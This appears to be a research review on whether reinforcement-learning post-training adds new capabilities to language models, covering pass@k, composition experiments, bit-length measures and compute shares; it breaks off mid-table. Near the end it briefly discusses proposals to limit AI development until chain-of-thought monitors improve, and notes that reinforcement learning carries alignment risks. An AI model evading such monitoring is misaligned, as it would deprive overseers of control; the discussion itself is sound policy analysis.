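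In each round of their remedy, they first sample 256 answers per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve, and run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Three rounds on each of five models with 7 to 8 billion weights raised pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

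That is a large gain in what the models can reach from only about 60 worked solutions, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does alone, since the teacher may have supplied the missing methods. At least three of the five starting models had also already been through post-training. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating new solutions from outside can extend what a model reaches.

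### Agents that search for information

Results may also differ for agents, models that act in several steps and use tools. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up the director and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of tool use.

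They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and another by SFT on expert searches, both on the same 200 questions. The table gives the number of problems, out of 100 of each kind, that each version solved at least once with k = 64 and T = 5.

| Task | Starting model | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

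Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what the agent can do on dependent searches, but the evidence for that is weak. GRPO gained five problems over the starting model and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and SFT is stronger. GRPO solved nine problems that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that GRPO missed, a split at least as uneven as chance would produce about 2% of the time. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so neither comparison measures the distance from a base model.

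*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, reports larger gains for a search agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air. One task was to write reports on biomedical questions, graded by how many of the expected facts they contained. Because the grades aren't simply right or wrong, the researchers used max@k, the best grade in k attempts. Training raised max@k at every k they tested, up to 16. After three rounds of training, one attempt was as good as the starting model's best of eight, and the better of two attempts beat its best of sixteen.

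The researchers take this to mean that the trained agent solves problems in two attempts that the old one couldn't solve in sixteen. But the average grade could also rise if every report were slightly more complete. Sixteen attempts is also a small number for this debate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model still led by more than 8 points at 64 attempts and lost its lead only at 256.

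A second test tracked individual questions that require searching for one entity. The trained model solved 37% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, counting a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. These questions weren't in its training set. The starting model would have solved some of them with more attempts, even without training. If it has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, it has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts. Giving the starting model another 16 attempts at the same questions would show how much of the 37% is due to chance.

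### What a finite number of attempts can show

Guessing distorts this measure most when few answers are possible. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the model solved every problem.

They suggest fixing a level of reliability instead. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is that share, then

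pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ,

so pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weights shift toward τ = 0 as k grows. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%. Averaged over five kinds of problem that differed from the training data, GRPO raised the share solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. Whether GRPO added capability depends on the threshold, and the measure leaves that choice to whoever uses it.

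Sampling temperature also matters. Yue and colleagues found that their base model did worse at temperatures above 1, where its text became less coherent, while the trained model was fairly stable. Training also makes a model's answers more alike, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better, but the base model still solved more problems.

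Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both set top-p, a sampling setting, to 0.95, which means the model samples each token only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A solution that needs a token outside that set has zero probability, though it would have a small chance without the cut-off. If capability means what a model can reach in many attempts, changing top-p can therefore add or remove capabilities without changing the weights.

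No number of failures can prove that a problem is out of reach. If a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n, which is 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. Ruling out a one-in-a-million success rate at the same confidence would take about three million attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results can't establish whether reinforcement learning creates solutions the base model lacks. The same limitation applies to claims that training expanded a model's reach, since the starting model might have succeeded on the next attempt.

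### One success in 100,000 tries

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 tries. On AIME, that is far worse than picking numbers at random, so the success is no evidence of ability. But random text would practically never produce a long program that passes thorough tests, so on a task like that, even this rate shows that the model has learned a great deal about programming.

It also matters whether anyone can recognize a success. With a proof checker or a good set of tests, a user could run the model about 300,000 times and have a 95% chance of getting a solution. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities should take that seriously, because an attacker may be able to pay for that many tries. Without a checker, the user would have to find the one right answer among 99,999 wrong ones.

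Ordinary RLVR would struggle to make such a skill reliable by training on that problem alone, because only about one in 12,500 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Training on easier problems first might raise the success rate. If training eventually brought it to 50%, the model would be 50,000 times as likely to succeed on any one attempt as it was before.

If every text with a non-zero probability counts as a capability, this training added none. But a network with random weights also gives every possible text some probability, so by that standard pretraining adds no capability either. Yue and colleagues avoid this conclusion by considering only numbers of attempts that are practical to run. With that limit, they can reasonably claim that a base model given a few hundred attempts usually solves the mathematics problems that it would solve reliably after ordinary RLVR. This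 doesn't mean that the base model could already solve those problems in the sense that matters to a user who gets one answer and can't check it.

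## Capability as a skill that was absent before post-training

A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts may have a method it rarely uses, or it may just have been lucky. This suggests a third meaning of capability, a procedure that the model can carry out. In this sense, post-training adds a capability if it enables the model to follow a procedure that it couldn't follow before, even in many attempts.

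Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to testing whether a skill was absent before post-training, because nobody can list everything a web-trained model has read. A method that first shows up after reinforcement learning may have been in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, attribute much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning to this problem. To avoid it, researchers either invent a task that no website describes and teach its parts separately, or pretrain a small model from scratch on data they have generated.

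### Composing functions learned separately

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented a task. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem nests two, and so on. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages:

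1. They showed the model the definition of a function and asked for its output on a given string. They kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. This is rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. The model now had to know each function by its name.
2. They divided the functions into two sets and ran reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems built from one set, rewarding only a correct final answer. The test problems nested functions from the other set, which the model had only ever seen one at a time.

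One Level 3 problem is to evaluate func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function removes the vowels, which gives "htk". The next doubles each letter, which gives "hhttkk", and the last alternates lower and upper case, which gives the answer, "hHtTkK". A model trained only by rejection fine-tuning applied a single function and answered "hToEk". After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model left out the doubling and answered "hTk". After reinforcement learning on Level 2 problems, it got the right answer, though it repeated much of the work.

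| Second-stage training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Level 1 | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on Level 2 | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included Level 2 problems also raised accuracy on Level 4 from 1% to 15%, and the model still solved a few percent of Level 5 problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach nesting, and neither did rejection fine-tuning on nested problems.

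The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target (for instance, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including nested functions raised it to 35%, although none of this reinforcement learning involved Countdown. A model trained on nested string functions without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

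Yuan and colleagues also found that, at Level 5, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024. They call this clear evidence of a new skill, because on natural mathematics problems the lead usually shrinks with more attempts. But the lead can also grow when training makes very rare solutions less rare. If training raised a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the lead would be 0.1 points on one attempt and about 63 points on 1,024.

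The kinds of mistakes the model made are better evidence. Before reinforcement learning on nested problems, more than half of its Level 3 responses ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and most failures came from getting a single function wrong.

It is less clear that the original Llama lacked the skill. The first stage trained it on 116,000 answers that each stopped after one function, which could have taught it to stop there. Giving the original model nested problems with the definitions included would show whether it could already trace them, but the paper doesn't report this test.

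### Shortcuts in a known grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make the related objection that Llama's pretraining may already have supported composition, so they pretrained a 12-layer network from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules expand a letter into a string or contract the string back into the letter. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining data contained only randomly generated chains of these single steps.

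The researchers built each long word from a single letter, and in post-training the model had to contract the word back to that letter. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, so an invalid step did not lower the reward if the answer was right. The model could write at most 256 tokens, and only the easiest of the five levels had a step-by-step solution that fitted within that limit.

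In 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, 3 and 1 of 16 at the next two, and none of the 32 at the two hardest. All 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels failed, so its average success rate there was probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as contracting "bae" directly to "a" or making two independent contractions at once. Direct contractions became common after about 5,000 training iterations and more common than single steps at around 12,500.

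This is stronger evidence of a new procedure than the string experiment, because the researchers knew what the pretraining data contained. But the base model may have failed the hardest problems partly because its step-by-step solutions exceeded the token limit. If so, some of what it gained was the ability to write shorter solutions. A test with a longer limit would help to distinguish that from a new procedure.

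Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference using GRPO's advantages. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). Adding these up over the attempts that contain the rewrite gives

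√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

GRPO therefore tends to encourage a rewrite only if it is more common among successes than among failures. If two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the total is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning throws the failures away and trains on the whole successful attempt, including the invalid step. (The derivation ignores some details of the algorithm, such as its penalty for moving away from the reference model.)

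The team then tried a larger model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logic gates with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for this method, with 16 attempts at each. It had rarely solved any of them before reinforcement learning, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

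The model's shortcuts generalized, but not very far. It learned to simplify "X XOR (Y XOR Y)" to X and did so correctly on all 20 test circuits where the rule applied. It also simplified "X OR (Y XOR Y)" to X on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required this. It never simplified "(X AND Y) OR X" to X, a rule with a different structure, despite 11 opportunities.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

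Zhang and colleagues studied how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining covered. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, so that lucky guesses wouldn't count.

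On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gain was as large as 42 points, but it disappeared when the training problems were much easier or much harder.

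They conclude that both sides of the debate are right, but about different problems. Reinforcement learning sharpens skills that pretraining has covered well, and extends skills at the "edge of competence", where the model usually but not always fails. This could explain why base models catch up on standard mathematics benchmarks, but it's hard to confirm because nobody can measure how thoroughly web pretraining covered those problems.

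### Complete solutions and their parts

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities depends on two properties of the model before that training. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each necessary step when the prompt supplies the right input and specifies which step to take. Coverage equals the lowest success rate on any step, since one missing skill can block the whole solution.

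| Regime | Support | Coverage | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | High | High | Makes existing solutions more reliable |
| Composition-limited | Low | High | Can teach the combination, if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Low | Low | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

High support with low coverage would mean that the model solves problems without the skills they supposedly require. Qu treats this as a sign of a problem with the measurements or the list of skills.

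To test the framework, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of examples and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's accuracy on one attempt, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning.

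| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The models in the third row performed F and G almost perfectly as separate tasks, but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, because they never produced a complete solution during training that GRPO could reinforce.

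Gemma did just as badly on the test problems before reinforcement learning, yet it improved to 47.6%. Qu found that, before this training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. Gemma already had this capability if the term means what a model can reach in enough attempts, but there is a good case that training created it if the term means a procedure the model can carry out. After training, allowing 64 attempts raised Gemma's score only to 50.0%, so the trained model seems to succeed almost every time on some problems, or in some of the three runs, and fail on the rest.

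The framework's second measure, coverage, is less well supported. After training on F and 300 mixed sequences, the models almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A test of isolated skills can therefore miss a skill, just as a probe can miss information. Qu tested 18 fine-tuned models, including those trained on F and 100 mixed sequences. All nine that had solved any test problem beforehand improved, but only Gemma improved among the nine that had solved none. Support alone predicts 17 of the 18 outcomes, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage adds predictive power.

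Support may also explain a conflict with the string experiment. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do modular arithmetic with relabelled numbers, then ran reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning helped only if the SFT data had included chains of two, even though the model had learned to solve the individual kinds of problem. They describe this as "in tension with" Yuan and colleagues' result. But Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, which their model could sometimes solve already. Chains of three to five may have been too hard for the model to earn any rewards.

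### Whether composition counts as a new capability

Defenders of the Baichuan conclusion can reply that a model composing known parts still relies on pretraining, and there is good evidence that it does. In the grammar experiment, the shortcuts didn't develop reliably when contractions seldom followed one another in the pretraining data, even when the overall share of contractions matched that of a successful run. Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence when they varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems about a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning didn't transfer to the second setting when that share was 0 or 0.1%, but at 1% it worked even on problems ten times as long as those the model had been trained on in that setting.

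Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to easily teach a model a strategy it lacks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one version of their model to work only backward from the result. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suit this strategy, but left it at about 12% on problems that call for working forward. A version that had learned both strategies improved from 47.0% to 95.7% overall, mostly by learning which one to use.

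*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) uses arc-dsl, a small programming language for grid puzzles, on which the base model had no ability. SFT taught the model the skill of composition, and reinforcement learning preserved that skill but didn't create it. The paper suggests that earlier positive results drew on abilities from pretraining. In this case, the skill still came from post-training, which includes SFT.

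A capability can depend on pretraining and still be absent before post-training. A child who knows the times tables and can add still has to learn long multiplication, and most people would call that a new skill. Every computer program combines a few basic instructions, so if combining existing skills never counted as a new capability, no program could do anything new. But not every combination should count, because a model that can already trace nested functions gains little when it is given a new pair of them.

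A reasonable test of whether a skill was absent is whether the model could already combine the parts when prompted to. The string experiment doesn't settle this. The grammar experiment comes closer to showing that the skill was absent, since the base model had never seen the shortcuts and failed the hardest problems in tens of thousands of attempts. It's therefore a fairly clear counterexample to the strong claim that post-training can add nothing, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that pretraining supplies most of what a model can do.

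These experiments also show a gap in the Baichuan argument. Probe accuracy on f and g could stay steady throughout training while the model learned to compute f(g(x)), so steady accuracy on the separate functions can't rule out a new skill that combines them.

### How far the small experiments carry over

Most of these experiments use models with 100 million to 8 billion weights, on tasks where the parts are known and a program can check every answer. Real mathematics and programming can be broken into parts in many ways, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the skills are also less distinct.

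The finding that models need practice at combining skills has the most support from other studies. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach separate mathematical skills. Models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that required two together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues found the same when three models of 4 to 8 billion weights had to update data structures such as lists and trees. Training on single operations barely helped with sequences of different operations, while training on sequences helped with both. A pilot study on tool use found preliminary signs of the same pattern.

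They also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on worked solutions. SFT did well on problems of the same length as those in training but fell off sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. The structure of a problem matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models directly on Countdown. The models learned to handle more numbers and new shapes of expression, but remained weak on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

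*Composition-RL* (2026) extends the evidence to models with up to 30 billion weights. It trains models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first, then tests them on chains of three. The 4-billion-weight model reached 69.4% accuracy after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For the largest model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But the models trained on the original problems already solved many of the chains, so this is evidence that practice strengthens composition, not that the skill had been absent.

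The negative results may carry over to larger training runs less well than the positive ones. Qu's reinforcement learning lasted only 150 updates, and Gemma's outcome depended on a handful of early successes. A run that samples a hundred times as many attempts should find solutions that are a hundred times rarer. A much larger run could therefore still teach a model to solve problems that gave these small models nothing to learn from.

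## How much information and computation post-training adds

Small experiments can show that post-training sometimes creates a skill, but the Baichuan conclusion is only that pretraining *mostly* fixes capability. Testing that conclusion requires measuring how much post-training contributes. Two natural measures are the information post-training adds to a model and the computation it uses, and they lead to quite different answers.

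### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and others (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the claim that pretraining mostly fixes what a model can do. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches the model which formats to use with people. Their evidence was LIMA, a model with 65 billion weights that they fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lin and others (2024) then designed a prompt that got a base model to follow instructions without changing its weights.

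OpenAI had reported a similar result in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. These figures are more direct evidence than the Baichuan probe because they measure the accuracy of the model's own answers. But they cover only multiple-choice questions and a kind of post-training that predates large-scale RLVR.

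Raghavendra and others (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to predict that fine-tuning on a few examples should bring a model to its best performance. Many tasks needed far more, so they called the hypothesis incomplete. Chen and others (2025) trained only a model's output layer and found that this wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. That result bears on the Baichuan study too, since Yan and colleagues looked for improved expression in the same layer.

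Much of this dispute is about what words mean. The hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", or specify how little training counts as superficial, so the same experiment can support or refute it depending on how those terms are defined.

### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a length in bits. They define a task T by a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For school arithmetic, a program's score is the share of problems it gets right. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

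C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The shortest program that reaches 90% accuracy on arithmetic problems written in English would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English. If the program can use a language model's weights θ without counting them toward its length, the length of the shortest program is the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many complex tasks need only a short program once the pretrained weights are available.

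This puts the different kinds of evidence on one scale, because each way of adapting a model can be written as a program:

- **Training data.** The program contains some examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. The model itself compresses the examples, so text it finds predictable takes very few bits.
- **Adapters.** The program contains a small set of trained weights and adds them to the model.
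- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt and puts it in front of every question.

The length includes the script and everything stored in it, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

Some of the programs were only about 500 bytes long. The pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, a gain of more than 40 points. A 151-kilobyte program, about 275 times as long, raised the same model to 78.4%, or about 6 points higher. In English–French translation, 499 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Five hundred bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic or French, so most of these gains must come from what the model had already learned.

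Base models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, a test of following instructions. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, stopped improving on GSM8K only at about 6.2 gigabytes. Lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference for the post-trained versions of the two models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and post-training reduces the information needed to reach it.

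The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so every estimate is an upper bound based on the shortest program found so far. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 6 gigabytes, so a program of that length can hold a complete replacement for the model. The largest fine-tuning dataset in the study takes up about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training could be much shorter than one that stored the resulting weights. The developers of both models had also included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which is a simpler explanation for part of the drop afterward.

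### Why both sides can cite this result

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to the 545 bytes. They can also point out that when the researchers adapted a randomly initialized copy of Olmo 3 7B in the same ways, it never got more than 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained one. Critics can point to the best scores. SmolLM3 reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training and 82.8% after it, and on IFEval the figures were 49.6% and 70.5%. No program that the researchers tried, of any length, got the base model that far. (As with failed attempts in pass@k, this doesn't prove that no such program exists.)

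The definition also favours the supporters because it limits how long a program can be but not how long it can run. A few kilobytes of code could generate arithmetic problems, check the answers, and train the model by reinforcement learning for a year. The model would then count as easily adaptable, at the start of that year, to whatever arithmetic it could do at the end. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that starts with only those rules can learn to beat every human by playing against itself. A short program therefore doesn't show that the model already had a skill, since the skill may just be computable from a short description.

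RLVR also adds little information. If a checker marks a million attempts right or wrong, the marks contain at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The problems add more, but the total is still tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Yet those marks can be enough to select a new procedure and make it reliable, as in the experiments with composed functions and grammar shortcuts.

Facts, by contrast, usually can't be computed from a short rule. A model can't work out the birth dates of 10,000 obscure painters, so someone has to supply them. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes learning new knowledge from small specialized collections of text after pretraining as highly data-inefficient, and proposes generating many varied texts from the originals to make it work. Counting bits therefore gives good support to the claim that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge,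 but much weaker support to the same claim about procedures.

### The share of computation

For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Baichuan-33B was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned (SFT) on about 4 million, so fine-tuning used a little over a millionth as much computation as pretraining. The study's finding that probe accuracy stayed level is therefore evidence about very light fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was less negligible in the information it could add. If a million tokens of fine-tuning text compress to 2 bits each (an assumed figure), they come to 250 kilobytes, which is more than the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%. So it's not surprising that so little training improved the written answers so much.

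Post-training now takes a much larger share of computation than it used to. Technical reports from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show the growth. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took 2.664 million processor-hours and post-training took 5,000, or 0.2% as much. The training that produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the same base took about 147,000 hours, or 5.5% as much as pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, the company put the computation budget for post-training at more than 10% of that used for pretraining. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as running "at pretraining scale". Some companies now treat how they divide computation as a matter of public interest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computation among three things that the company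 reports about its own development.

Pretraining still accounts for most of the computation used to train DeepSeek's models, but its share of the computation doesn't measure its share of the capability. Returns also diminish within each stage. Khatri and others (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how accuracy grows during reinforcement learning. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, and the level at which it flattened depended on the training recipe. Doubling the computation used for reinforcement learning can therefore bring a large gain or almost none, depending on where a model is on the curve.

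Progress at the leading companies offers rougher evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but one change in one trend could have many causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026, looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's scores sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The thread suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. This explanation fits the different dates better than a single cause affecting the whole industry at once, but it rests on two companies and sparse data, and other people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that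 help its researchers.

### Midtraining and what base models can already do

Dividing information or computation between pretraining and post-training requires knowing where pretraining ends. That boundary is partly a matter of labelling, because midtraining data includes instructions and worked solutions. A company that moves a dataset from SFT to midtraining makes its base model more capable and its post-training less important, even if the finished model is the same. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided some of this problem by using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage in most of their experiments.

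In October 2026, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured how much of an agent's ability is present at this point. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that a model has to fix by exploring and editing a project's code. The usual testing programs assume a model that follows instructions, so they built one for models that only continue text:

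1. They wrote the task as a log that alternates between notes, commands and the output of those commands.
2. They began each log with three steps from a run by an instruction-tuned model, after checking that these steps didn't give away the solution.
3. The base model continued the log. A program ran each command it wrote and added the output.
4. If the model submitted without changing any code, or kept repeating a command, it got one hint. If it did so again, the run ended.

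Six open base models solved between 7% and 38% of the problems in one attempt. On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when the log combined ordinary notes with marked-up commands. The weights were identical, so the difference is a clear example of the gap between ability and expression that the Baichuan study describes.

The researchers also followed a model of their own, with 30 billion weights, through five stages of pretraining.

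| End of stage | What the stage added | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Questions and answers, instructions | 10.15% |
| 3 | Records of agents at work, longer texts | 27.30% |
| 4 | Still longer texts | 29.95% |
| 5 | Still longer texts | 30.65% |

Stage 2 mostly taught the model to use the interface. The share of its tool calls that were valid rose from 80% to 97%, but only 36% of its runs produced a change that could be applied to the code. After stage 3, 64% did. The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from the agent data, because the model's context window also grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens in stage 3, and the earlier checkpoint was run beyond the context length it had trained on.

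Qin and colleagues call all five stages pretraining. But developers also fine-tune models on records of agents at work, and if this team had added the records during fine-tuning, the same 17-point gain might have counted as a result of post-training.

Their results are also relevant to the plateau in the Baichuan pretraining curves. Over the last third of stage 3, the share of software problems solved rose by 4.35 points, while the average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by 0.09. Evidently, a model's score on questions like those in the Baichuan study can stay level while its ability to carry out long tasks improves.

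Post-training then added a good deal more.

| | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Tested its changes | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Submitted its solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
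| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Qin and colleagues infer that base models already have several parts of the workflow and that post-trained models carry them out more reliably. That seems right for Qwen, whose base model solved 56.2% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, more than its post-trained version solved in one. But the MiMo base model solved only 59.4% in eight attempts, while its post-trained version solved 74.0% in one. The comparison is only descriptive, because the base and post-trained models were tested with different programs and the base models were given the three opening steps.

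### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In late 2026, how much post-training adds became part of a dispute about regulating the pace of AI development. On 22 November, Pachocki published perplexity measurements for OpenAI's base models and proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The proposal assumes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better text prediction. Pachocki expects more such abilities when log-perplexity falls to 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

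Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could spend the time finding better ways to train models. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese technology column, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The table compares them with Epoch AI's public scores.

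| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
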